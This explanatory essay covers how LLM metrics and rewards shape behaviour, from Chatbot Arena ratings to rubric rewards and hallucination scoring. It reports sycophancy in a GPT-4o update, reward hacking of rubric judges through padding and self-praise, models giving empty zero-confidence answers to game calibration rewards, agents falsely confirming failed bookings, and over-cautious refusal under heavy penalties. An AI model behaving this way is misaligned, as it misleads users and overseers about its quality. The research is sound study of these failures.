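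This is stronger evidence that better metrics make better models than most of the work on BLEU provides, because the optimiser was the same for both metrics and people judged the results. But the researchers had trained their hired labellers to share their own view of a good summary, so the reward model only had to capture the taste of one fairly uniform group. With enough optimisation, an earlier version of the reward model also made the summaries worse, an example of the overoptimisation that Gao and colleagues later measured.

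The reward model was also biased towards longer summaries. When labellers made small edits to improve a summary, the largest reward model tested scored the edited version higher 82.8 per cent of the time, almost as often as other people preferred it (84.1 per cent). When the improvements shortened the summary, the figures were only 62.6 per cent for the model and 76.4 per cent for people. The trained models learned to write longer summaries. After the researchers corrected for length, people preferred these to the users' summaries about 5 percentage points less often, though they still chose the larger model's summaries about 65 per cent of the time.

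### How Chatbot Arena turns votes into ratings

Labellers who follow detailed instructions are expensive. Chatbot Arena, a public website that opened in 2023, gets comparisons from its visitors for free. *Chatbot Arena* (2024), the platform's paper, describes a dataset of 100,000 votes. As *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) explains, a visitor types a prompt and sees answers from two unnamed models side by side. The visitor can continue the conversation, then votes for one of the models, for a tie, or for "both are bad". The site reveals the models' names only after the vote.

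A simple win rate would flatter a model that happened to meet weak opponents. Arena instead fits a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each language model i a strength πᵢ and assumes that

P(i beats j) = πᵢ / (πᵢ + πⱼ).

Suppose model A wins three quarters of its votes against B, and B wins two thirds of its votes against C. Giving A, B and C strengths of 6, 2 and 1 fits both results and implies that A would beat C six times out of seven, even if voters never compare the two directly. Rewriting this calculation with the logarithms of the strengths gives the formula that Stiennon and colleagues used. Their reward model scores individual summaries, whereas Arena gives each language model one score that averages over whatever visitors chose to ask.

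Arena reports results on the chess rating scale, where a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. A lead of 100 points means winning 64 per cent of votes, and a lead of 17 means winning 52.4 per cent. A model's rank near the top of the table can therefore depend on very small differences in how often people prefer it.

### The dispute over private testing

By 2025, a high rank on Arena brought companies press coverage and customers. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined about two million votes on 243 models to investigate what companies did to rank highly. Some of the researchers disclose that they work at Cohere, whose models compete on Arena.

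Singh and colleagues' central finding was that companies could privately test unreleased models under false names, see how they scored, and publish only the one they liked best. The researchers counted 27 private models from Meta in the first three months of 2025, all shortly before it released Llama 4, and 10 from Google. They found none from academic laboratories. The conference version of *The Leaderboard Illusion* adds that the company with 27 private models then released one publicly, and it ranked second.

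As with any best-of-n selection, the winner's score overstates its quality. The researchers showed this on the real site by entering two identical copies of one Cohere model. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine other models between them.

Arena disputed much of this in a published reply. It fairly objected that the error margins of the identical copies overlap. If the margins of about 21 points are the usual 95 per cent intervals, two identical models would differ by 17 points or more about a quarter of the time. Arena also rejected the paper's simulation of how much private testing raises the best score. The paper puts the gain at about 100 points for 10 variants in one passage and about 50 points for 20 in another, and the size depends on how much the researchers assumed the variants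 would differ. In Arena's own simulation, the gain was about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, and it shrank towards zero as new votes came in after release.

The two sides were partly measuring different things. *Feedback on Figure 7*, an unsigned technical note on the simulation, separates luck from real differences between variants, treats luck as negligible once votes accumulate, and argues that helping a company find its best model is part of a benchmark's job. New votes remove the luck, but not the effect of choosing, from 27 versions, the one whose manner most appeals to Arena's visitors. Whether that version is really the best depends on how well votes follow true quality. Willison also objected that Arena's first response did not address the incentive to enter dozens of models and leave the losing scores unpublished.

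Arena said that any company could test privately and that it had published its rules in March 2024. Still, it planned to state more plainly that companies could test several variants. If a company had tested more than 10 variants at once, Arena also planned to mark the resulting score as provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in.

Companies can use private testing to select models, and they can also train on Arena's data. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of the data, while 83 open-weight models (ones anyone can download) had received under 30 per cent between them. The prompts are useful for training because some recur. Of those that Cohere received in December 2024, 7.3 per cent appeared again word for word in January.

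To see how much such data could help, the researchers trained three versions of a 7-billion-parameter model and varied only the share of training examples from Arena. They tested the results on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 Arena prompts with GPT-4o as judge, and on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge:

| Share of Arena data | Win rate against Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
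| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

This experiment shows that a model can double its score on one measure of chat quality without any gain in knowledge. Arena objected that no human voted in the experiment, so the result doesn't show that a model would rise by a similar amount on the site.

### What voters and judges like about an answer

Visitors to Arena volunteer their time and rarely have a reason to check facts, so confident and well-presented answers have an advantage. Surge AI reviewed 500 Arena votes and disagreed with 52 per cent of them. In one, the winning answer had invented a line of dialogue from *The Wizard of Oz*. Surge AI sells human-labelled data and has a commercial interest in doubting free votes, so its percentage deserves caution. It also reports that the version of Llama 4 Maverick that Meta entered on Arena responded to a question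 about the time with bullet points, bold type and emojis, but never answered it.

Using a language model as the judge doesn't remove these preferences. Quinn, Dylan and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation*, cite earlier findings that model judges favour long and fluent answers, are influenced by the order of the two answers they compare, and prefer text they wrote themselves. They studied agents, language models that carry out tasks with software tools. An agent may confirm a customer's booking in polished prose even though the booking system returned an error. A judge that reads only the conversation may accept the confirmation as correct, whereas a check of the booking database would show that the booking is missing.

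In one study, a judge model given generic instructions passed 17.3 per cent of the failed runs on a customer-service test. The researchers then had a language model repeatedly rewrite the instructions, keeping the versions that brought the judge's verdicts closest to the true outcomes of a set of example runs. The share fell by a third on new runs, to 11.5 per cent. This result rests on only three repetitions of the experiment, and the judge was a small model with 7 billion parameters. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the two sets of instructions.

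### How flattery got into GPT-4o

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and began to withdraw it three days later. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains in unusual detail how a change in the reward caused this.

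OpenAI trains its chat models on several reward signals, including correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. This signal is often useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But people also tend to approve of answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

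An invented example shows how a new signal can reverse what a model learns even though the old one stays in place. Suppose a user describes a rash business plan, and the model can write either a frank reply or a flattering one:

| Reply | Main reward | Thumbs-up reward | Total, weighted 80:20 | Total, weighted 50:50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frank | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.60 |
| Flattering | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.56 | 0.65 |

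With these numbers, the flattering reply scores higher once the thumbs-up signal has more than 40 per cent of the weight. OpenAI has not published its real weights. It also says that the update included changes to the use of memory and newer data, and that changes which had each looked beneficial alone may have together made the model sycophantic. The thumbs-up signal is therefore the most likely cause, but this is not proven. A forum post titled *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) quotes an earlier statement in which the company said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not allowed for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. A user can rate a reply seconds after reading it, long before finding out whether the business plan was good.

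OpenAI's usual checks did not stop the release. Results on its standard tests of mathematics, coding, chat and personality looked good, but none of the tests it required before a release measured sycophancy. OpenAI also gave the new version to a small number of users, who seemed to like it, and compared their reactions with those of other users. OpenAI says the measures in such trials include thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, side-by-side preferences and how much people use the model. The trial was a case of metric interference, because OpenAI had trained the model to win approval and then took approval as evidence that the training had worked.

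The least formal check came closest to catching the problem. Some of the experts who try out each model before release said that this model's behaviour felt slightly off, although they were more concerned about tone and did not name sycophancy. OpenAI chose the favourable numbers over their impressions and released the model, which it later called the wrong decision.

OpenAI restored the previous version and promised to add tests for sycophancy to its release process. It also said it would treat problems such as deception, unreliability and bad personality as reasons to block a release, even when the trial with users looks good. It planned to give more weight to hands-on testing and said it might let volunteers try some models early. Its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, promised changes to training and to the standing instructions that the model receives. These measures make it harder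 for user approval to override other evidence, but they don't make approval a better metric.

### HealthBench and the idea of a rubric

Unlike a vote, a rubric shows why one answer beat another, because it divides quality into separate criteria and records which ones each answer met. The best-known example is HealthBench, which OpenAI published in 2025 to test language models on medical conversations. According to *Dissecting HealthBench*, it contains 5,000 conversations and 48,562 criteria, which 262 physicians from 60 countries developed. *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) explains that each criterion is a statement worth a positive or negative number of points. The maximum is 10, according to TechRound. Most criteria apply to a single conversation, but some, including one about referring people to emergency care, apply to many.

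*EvidenceAgentBench* (2026), a later test that follows the same method, sets out the formula. The score is the points for the positive criteria that the answer meets, minus the penalties for the negative ones it meets, divided by all the positive points available. A negative total counts as zero. Suppose, as a simplified illustration, that a user reports chest pain and the rubric has four criteria:

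| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Tells the user to seek emergency care | 10 |
| Explains which symptoms are warning signs | 5 |
| Asks when the pain began | 5 |
| Suggests waiting until morning | −8 |

An answer that recommends emergency care and explains the warning signs scores 15/20, or 0.75. One that explains the signs and asks when the pain began, but suggests waiting, scores (10 − 8)/20, or 0.10.

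GPT-4.1, a language model, grades each answer one criterion at a time. OpenAI published physicians' own grades so that others could check a grader against them, and *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), a study of Google's AI-written medical summaries, checked its grader against a sample of them. The full set contains 60,896 grades but covers only the 34 criteria that many conversations share. In the part of HealthBench that the study used, 85 per cent of the criteria were specific to one conversation. Good agreement on the shared criteria is therefore only indirect evidence that the grader applies the conversation-specific ones correctly.

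### From checklist to reward

In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) turned such criteria into a training signal. Physicians could not write rubrics for tens of thousands of training questions, so a language model wrote them, usually from a good reference answer. One question is how much sodium bicarbonate to give a 65-kilogram patient with severe acidosis in the first four hours. The standard formula gives 780 milliequivalents (a unit of dose), but the safe starting dose is about 150. The rubric gives 5 points for recommending about 150 over four hours, 5 for applying the formula correctly, 4 for explaining that correcting the acidity too fast is dangerous, and fewer for such things as showing the steps of the calculation.

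The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, by reinforcement learning with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. They tried two ways of using a rubric. In one, the judge marked each criterion as met or unmet and a program added up the weights of those met. In the other, which worked better overall, the judge read the whole rubric and gave the answer a single mark from 1 to 10. Compared with a judge that gave a mark from 1 to 10 without a rubric, rubrics improved the HealthBench score by up to 31 per cent and the score on GPQA-Diamond, a set of very hard multiple-choice science questions, by up to 7 per cent. A fixed list of general criteria, such as being concise and correct, did worse than rubrics written for each question.

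A second experiment helps to explain the gain. Gunjal and colleagues trained on about 3,500 HealthBench conversations and tested on 1,000 others:

| Source of the training signal | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
| Plain judge | 23.9% |
| Judge with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric that people wrote | 34.8% |
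| Rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |

Showing the judge a good answer accounts for nearly two thirds of the improvement from 23.9 to 35.9 per cent. The rubric format adds another 4 points when the model that writes the rubric is also given a good answer. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from giving the judge expert knowledge it lacked.

Metric interference also weakens the HealthBench figures, because in the main comparison GPT-4o-mini was the judge in both training and the final test. The multiple-choice result doesn't have this problem, but it is much smaller.

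### What happens when training continues

A year later, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), who worked at Scale AI as Gunjal and colleagues had, examined this weakness in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a similar small model on medical and scientific questions, again using GPT-4o-mini as the judge in some runs, and GPT-OSS-120B, a stronger open model from OpenAI, in others. A panel of three leading models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, then checked the judges' decisions against the same rubrics.

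Every 25 training steps, the researchers measured what share of the criteria that the judge had newly begun to mark as met were rejected by all three panel members. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge on medical questions, the share rose from 39 to 65 per cent during training, so by the end most of the model's apparent progress came from satisfying a mistaken judge. With GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, the share stayed between 15 and 21 per cent. Scores on HealthBench, which was not used in training, showed a similar pattern. The model trained with the weaker judge reached its best score at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the other model was still improving when training ended.

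The judges made three kinds of error about equally often. They accepted answers that met only part of a criterion, inferred things the answers did not state, or accepted a related point in place of the required one. An example of the first kind would be passing an answer that gives a dose but no time limit when the criterion requires both. GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many errors as the stronger judge, but in nearly the same proportions.

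The most troubling result came from the stronger judge's medical run. The three panel members compared the trained model's answers with those of the original model. With the rubric, they preferred the trained model for 85.8 per cent of the questions, but when they judged the answers as a whole, without a rubric, they preferred the original for 78.4 per cent. On a scale from 1 to 7, the trained model scored 1.07 points higher than the original for completeness but 0.85 lower for factual correctness, 1.10 lower for relevance and 2.91 lower for conciseness.

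The rubrics' weighting may explain this. About 90 per cent of the weight went to criteria that an answer could meet by containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading, and under 9 per cent went to criteria that required it to be correct or to leave something out. Training raised the share of criteria met from 27.6 to 42.5 per cent for the first kind, but the share fell from 51.6 to 49.6 per cent for the second. The answers also grew much longer and made more false claims. A model that lists everything possibly relevant will meet many criteria of the first kind, and a line telling the user to see a doctor can earn points under almost any medical rubric. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) calls this rubric exploitation.

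No person compared the answers in this experiment, so the verdict on overall quality also comes from models. Model judges tend to favour long answers, but here they preferred the shorter ones, so that bias is unlikely to explain the verdict. Mahmoud and colleagues also point out that the link between the rubrics' balance and the longer answers is a correlation, and that they trained only once in each setting.

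They propose a way to detect the problem without a panel. The model generates answers with the rubric in its prompt, and a program measures how much probability the same model assigns to those answers without the rubric. The difference between the probabilities with and without the rubric narrows while the model learns the rubric's criteria. In all four main runs, it was smallest within 100 steps of the point where the panel's score peaked. The weaker judge's score kept rising almost to the end of the run, so it didn't indicate when to stop training.

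Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, found the same pattern with a newer model, Qwen3-8B, and tried to prevent it. They argued that fixed criteria are easy to exploit. If an answer can count as "well-organized" by opening with a bulleted summary, a model can learn to open every answer that way, whatever the content. They therefore left out a random 30 to 50 per cent of the criteria at each training step, using the same selection for all answers to a given question so that the rewards stayed comparable.

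On scientific questions, the score from a stronger judge fell 21.5 points from its peak under ordinary training and 16.4 points when about half of the criteria were randomly left out. Leaving out criteria therefore reduced the decline but didn't prevent it. The two peaks were about equally high, so a developer who stopped training at the peak would have gained almost nothing from the omission.

In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), researchers gave judges known biases to see how a model in training would find them. The paper lists flattery, length and self-praise among the tricks observed in earlier work. In self-praise, an answer describes its own thoroughness, and a careless judge may accept the description as evidence.

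### Do finer criteria remove exploitation or move it?

One response to these findings is to make each criterion so precise that a judge has little room for error. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) recommends having a program check a criterion wherever possible, and otherwise showing the judge only the material needed for that criterion. Fluent prose does not affect a program that checks for a dose of 150. A third of the errors that Mahmoud and colleagues catalogued came from criteria that demanded two things when the answer supplied one, and splitting each such criterion in two should prevent many of these errors. In their experiments, replacing the weaker judge with the stronger one also cut the loss in overall quality from 2.26 points to 0.95 for medical questions and from 1.65 to 0.31 for scientific ones.

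The case against is that precision doesn't correct faults that no criterion covers. An expert can list the facts a good answer should contain, but nobody can list every way an answer might mislead, ramble or sound overconfident. Splitting the required facts into smaller pieces might even worsen these faults, because the model would earn a separate reward for including each piece. On this view, a perfect judge with an incomplete rubric would still train a model to write long, inaccurate answers, and the medical run with the stronger judge came close to demonstrating that.

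Penalties are the obvious remedy, but they are hard to write. When Gunjal and colleagues removed the negative criteria from their rubrics, the HealthBench score stayed at 37.2 per cent. They suspect that the model that wrote the rubrics could not predict the mistakes that mattered. Physicians seem to do somewhat better, since criteria about errors and omissions carry 22.5 per cent of the weight in the HealthBench rubrics they wrote. A broad penalty for any false statement would cover errors that nobody foresaw, but the judge would have to find the false statements unaided, and rubrics are meant to avoid that kind of open-ended assessment.

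Present evidence suggests that finer criteria make exploitation less severe and shift the remaining exploitation towards whatever the rubric leaves out. To test this directly, researchers could keep the same judge and questions, give much more weight to correctness and brevity, and ask people which answers they prefer. Mahmoud and colleagues name reweighting and targeted penalties as the next steps but have not yet tried them.

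## Right-or-wrong grading and the incentive to guess

Many benchmarks avoid the difficulties of rubrics by asking questions that have one correct answer. A correct answer earns one point and any other response earns nothing, so a false answer scores the same as "I don't know". Guessing can therefore raise a model's score but never lower it. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that this helps to explain why language models still hallucinate (produce plausible falsehoods with apparent confidence). The researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong because Kalai was born in autumn.

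"Why Language Models Hallucinate" makes two claims. The first is that pretraining produces some false statements for statistical reasons, even if the training text contains none. The second is that later training could remove these errors, but right-or-wrong grading rewards models that guess. The second claim would hold even if the first were wrong, because the incentive to guess is the same whatever made the model uncertain.

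### Errors that pretraining makes likely

A model can learn spelling from examples because spelling follows patterns. Birthdays don't, so a model can't work out a stranger's birthday if the date wasn't in its training data. It will still tend to give a date, because pretraining with a logarithmic score teaches it to match the probabilities of real text, where a date nearly always follows "was born on".

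Kalai and colleagues make this precise by comparing two tasks: writing true statements and sorting statements into true and false. For the sorting task, half the statements are true ones from the training text and half are plausible errors chosen at random. Any language model can do the sorting if we count a statement as true whenever the model gives it a probability above 1/E, where E is the number of possible errors. They proved that

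error rate in writing ≥ 2 × (error rate in sorting) − V/E − δ.

Here V is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ, measures the model's miscalibration by comparing the total probability it gives to the statements above the cut-off with their actual share of the text. Pretraining tends to make δ small, because a model with a large δ could improve its logarithmic score just by rescaling those probabilities. For birthdays that never appeared in the training text, sorting right dates from wrong ones is no better than chance, so the first term is about 1. There are 364 wrong dates for every right one, so V/E is tiny. A well-calibrated model that has learned to name a date will therefore almost always get it wrong.

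A method that goes back to Alan Turing can estimate how many facts are missing from a model's training text. The share of facts that appear exactly once in a sample is a good estimate of the chance that the next fact will be new. If 20 per cent of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20 per cent of birthdays wrong. The full theorem subtracts some small corrections, so with 100 million training examples and perfect calibration, it guarantees an error rate of at least about 18 per cent.

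The theorem assumes that facts are random and unrelated to one another, so it covers only some hallucinations. It implies nothing about facts that the training text repeats, such as the capitals of countries, which models rarely get wrong. It also doesn't cover errors with other causes. In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK", probably because it processes tokens instead of letters. DeepSeek-R1, a related model that reasons at length before answering, counts letters reliably.

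The theorem also applies only to models that match the probabilities of text. A program that answered a fixed list of questions, used a calculator for arithmetic, and said "I don't know" to everything else would never hallucinate. Later training can make a language model behave more like this program, but developers have little reason to do this if it lowers the scores they care about.

### How ten benchmarks grade "I don't know"

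Kalai and colleagues checked ten benchmarks from influential leaderboards in mid-2025. Nine grade each response as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". These include the science test GPQA; SWE-bench, which tests whether a model can fix real software; and Humanity's Last Exam, which has 2,500 difficult questions from dozens of fields.

The tenth, WildBench, uses a model judge to score replies to real user requests out of 10. Under its instructions, a poor reply that doesn't help the user gets 3 or 4, and a fair reply with problems such as factual errors or hallucinations gets 5 or 6. An honest "I don't know" could therefore score lower than a partly invented answer.

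The sample of ten is small, and the researchers chose it for influence. HELM, one of the collections they examined, contains hundreds of tests. "I don't know" is the correct answer on some of them, but none of those is among the five on its main leaderboard.

Humanity's Last Exam also reports a calibration error, which compares a model's stated confidence with how often it is right. Kalai and colleagues object that this doesn't measure hallucination either, because a model that was always wrong and always stated zero confidence would have a calibration error of zero.

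### Penalties for wrong answers

Suppose a model has a 30 per cent chance of answering a question correctly. Under right-or-wrong grading, a guess earns 0.3 points on average and "I don't know" earns 0. Guessing scores higher on average than declining to answer whenever the chance of being right is above zero.

A penalty for errors changes this. If a wrong answer costs L points and the chance of being right is p, the expected score for answering is

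p − (1 − p)L,

which is positive only when p is greater than L/(1 + L). To make answering worthwhile only above some confidence threshold t, the benchmark can set L = t/(1 − t), since L/(1 + L) then equals t. For a threshold of 0.75 the penalty is 3 points (the 2025 paper misprints it as 2), and the guess at 30 per cent confidence is worth 0.3 − 0.7 × 3 = −1.8. Here are the expected scores for other cases:

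| Chance of being right | No penalty | Penalty 1 (t = 0.5) | Penalty 3 (t = 0.75) | Penalty 9 (t = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.30 | −0.40 | −1.80 | −6.00 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

India's JEE, an entrance exam for engineering students, and earlier versions of the American SAT have already used penalties like these. Kalai and colleagues also suggest stating the penalty in the question, because how confident a model should be before it answers depends on the use. Inventing the meaning of an acronym, for example, does less harm than inventing the capacity of a lift. If the penalty is hidden, a model that is cautious enough for one penalty will be too cautious for another. Stating it lets a single model do best at every threshold by answering only when its confidence is high enough.

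The other suggestion is to change the benchmarks that developers already compete on. A separate hallucination test does little good if a model loses points on nine other tests by declining to answer.

### A trial with four models

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the work, published in *Nature*, gives an example of how accuracy can favour the less reliable model. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini has slightly higher accuracy than its GPT-5-mini. But o4-mini answers almost everything and is wrong on more than three quarters of the questions, while GPT-5-mini often declines to answer and makes far fewer errors.

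The researchers then used SimpleQA to test a simple way of reducing hallucinations. A model answers each question twice and checks whether its answers agree. If they don't, it declines to answer. The table shows the results before and after adding this check. The figures for wrong answers follow from the scores they report:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% | 43 → 52 |
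| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% | 5 → 28 |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% | 2 → 21 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% | 7 → 14 |

The check cut wrong answers by a third for Claude Opus 4.5 and by about two thirds for the other three models. But accuracy fell for all four, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected the check. The last column shows scores with a penalty of one point per error, and the check improved all of them.

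The penalty produced this reversal even when the question did not mention it. When the question did state the penalty, the models evidently became more cautious. GPT-5's score without the check rose from 0.05 to 0.18 points per question, and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22. But they were still not nearly cautious enough. With stated penalties of 3 and 9, all four models had negative scores without the check, so they would have done better by never answering.

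This trial shows which scoring rule would lead a developer to adopt a more reliable system. It doesn't show that right-or-wrong grading caused the models' hallucinations, because it involved no training. We would need experiments that use the scoring rule as the training reward to show that.

### Adding stated confidence to the reward

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, ran such experiments. They used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-7B on questions with known answers. In one version the reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, a typical verifiable reward. In another, the model also had to state its confidence q, a number from 0 to 1, and the reward was

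c − (q − c)²,

where c is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. The part subtracted is the Brier score, or squared error. A correct answer with a confidence of 0.9 earns 0.99, and a wrong answer with the same confidence earns −0.81.

To see what this rewards, suppose the answer has a probability p of being right. The expected reward is

p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q².

Multiplying out the squares leaves 2pq − q², which is the same as

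p² − (q − p)².

The second term is zero when q = p and lowers the reward otherwise, so the model does best by stating the true probability. The expected reward is then p², which increases with p, so the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. If an answer has a 30 per cent chance of being right, stating a confidence of 0.3 gives an expected reward of 0.09, while stating 0.9 gives −0.27.

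Nobody has to choose a confidence threshold in advance. A student who wants a hint can read an answer with a confidence of 0.4, and a pharmacist can ignore any answer below 0.99.

Damani and colleagues trained the model on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, a benchmark whose questions require facts from more than one paragraph. They removed at least one of the necessary paragraphs from two thirds of the training questions, so the model often had good reason to be unsure. They then tested it on HotpotQA and on six other benchmarks, covering trivia, science, mathematics and common sense. The calibration error in the table is the average gap between stated confidence and the share of answers that were right, after sorting answers into ten groups by confidence:

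| Reward | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA calibration error | Accuracy on other tests | Calibration error on other tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness, with half a point for declining | 62.1% | 0.31 | 54.0% | 0.35 |
| Correctness minus squared error | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |
| Squared error only | 0% | 0.00 | 0% | 0.00 |

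The correctness reward made the model more overconfident on the other tests, where its calibration error rose from 0.40 to 0.46. On HotpotQA the error fell, but only because the model was right more often. The model stated a confidence above 0.9 for almost every answer. Subtracting the squared error from the reward almost eliminated the calibration error on HotpotQA and lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point.

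The gain carried over only partly to unfamiliar questions. A calibration error of 0.21 means the stated confidence was still wrong by 21 percentage points on average. A separate network trained to judge the correctness-only model's answers did almost as well, with errors of 0.07 on HotpotQA and 0.24 elsewhere, but it required running a second model.

Results were similar when the researchers trained models on mathematics. Accuracy was 72.7 per cent with the new reward and 72.9 per cent without it, while the calibration error was 0.10 with it and 0.26 without. The new reward helped the newer Qwen3-8B less on HotpotQA, reducing its calibration error from 0.36 to 0.23. The researchers used the new reward only on models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, so the experiments don't show how well the method works on the largest models.

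A model can also have a low calibration error by accident. On CommonsenseQA, one of the other tests, every version of the model was right about 90 per cent of the time. The correctness-only model stated 85 to 100 per cent confidence whatever the question, so it looked well calibrated there.

### How a model can exploit stated confidence

The bottom row of the table shows what happened when Damani and colleagues took the model they had already trained for correctness and rewarded it only for low squared error. The model soon gave empty or trivial answers with a confidence of zero. It was perfectly calibrated but answered nothing correctly, which Kalai and colleagues had warned could happen. The correctness term prevents this because an attempt with an honestly stated confidence of p earns p² on average, while an empty answer earns nothing.

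Not every proper scoring rule would work in place of the squared error. With the logarithmic score, the penalty for a confident mistake has no limit, and the point for a correct answer is too small to make up for the risk. By the formula, giving an answer that is certain to be wrong, with a confidence of zero, then scores higher than an honest attempt unless the attempt has at least about a 65 per cent chance of being right. In a toy task where the model had to predict the next draw from five options, training with the logarithmic score led it to stop answering, while training with the squared error led it to answer correctly 34.4 per cent of the time. On HotpotQA, however, the model trained with the logarithmic score kept answering and reached 59.5 per cent accuracy, so models don't always exploit a loophole in the reward.

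A subtler problem is that the reward depends on the grade, which may be wrong. If a grader accepts 20 per cent of the wrong answers to some kind of question, a model maximises its reward by stating the chance that the grader will accept its answer, which will be higher than the chance that the answer is true. Kalai and colleagues cite evidence that model judges sometimes accept long incorrect answers, even in mathematics. A model trained with such a judge could be perfectly calibrated on its training data and still be overconfident in use.

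A model's confidence can also be inconsistent. Damani and colleagues sampled several answers to the same question, of which at most one could be right, so the confidences should have added up to no more than 1. They came close to this on HotpotQA, but often added up to more than 1 on unfamiliar tests.

### When penalties teach too much caution

A model that declines every question never hallucinates, so a heavy penalty for wrong answers could produce a safe but useless model. During reinforcement learning, this can happen before the model has had a chance to improve. Suppose a model gets some kind of problem right in 20 per cent of attempts but could reach 80 per cent with practice. If a correct answer earns one point and declining earns half a point, an attempt earns only 0.2 on average. Training will make attempts rarer, and the model may never get the practice it needs. With the squared-error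 reward, an attempt earns 0.04 on average if the model honestly reports its 20 per cent confidence, and an empty answer earns 0, so training still slightly favours attempts.

Damani and colleagues give this as a reason to prefer their reward, but their results show little sign of the damage. When told to answer every HotpotQA question, the model that had earned half a point for declining was as accurate as the one trained with the squared error. Its confidence was much less accurate, presumably because training had taught it to judge only whether its chance of being right was above or below 50 per cent. A higher threshold would discourage more attempts, but they didn't test one.

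Caution also has drawbacks for users. Someone who can easily check an answer may prefer a guess to no answer. Kalai and colleagues concede that people rarely state a confidence threshold when they ask a question, and that sorting responses into right, wrong and "I don't know" leaves out useful replies such as "I would guess 1987". A model can cover that case by stating its confidence, but this helps only if the reader pays attention to it.

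### What AA-Omniscience measures

The best-known current test that penalises errors is AA-Omniscience, from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. It asks factual questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the version introduced in October 2026, reports three figures for each model. Accuracy is the share of all questions that the model answers correctly. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so it uses a penalty of 1. The hallucination rate is

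wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted).

The denominator leaves out correct answers, so the rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give a right one, not the share of its answers that are wrong.

In early December 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at maximum effort had the highest accuracy, 79 per cent, and the highest net score, 67. These figures imply that it answered 12 per cent of the questions wrongly and declined or partly answered the other 9 per cent. Its hallucination rate was about 57 per cent (12 of the 21 per cent it did not get right), although only about 13 per cent of its attempted answers were wrong. A hypothetical model that got 20 questions in 100 right, got 8 wrong and declined 72 would have a hallucination rate of only 10 per cent, but 29 per cent of its answers would be wrong.

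A low rate is therefore not evidence that a model knows much. In September, Artificial Analysis found the lowest rate, 1 per cent, in a tiny model, MiniCPM5-1B.

The rate varies widely among leading models. In December, Artificial Analysis reported 4 per cent for two Google models, Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort and Gemini 4 Argon at high effort, compared with about 57 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2.

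A high rate need not mean that a model guesses badly. With a penalty of 1, a model scores best by answering whenever its chance of being right is above 50 per cent. Claude Fable 5.2 was right on about 87 per cent of the questions it attempted, so its attempts gained far more points than they lost, though some may have had less than an even chance of being right. With a penalty of 9, the same answers would have scored −29, and declining every question would have been better.

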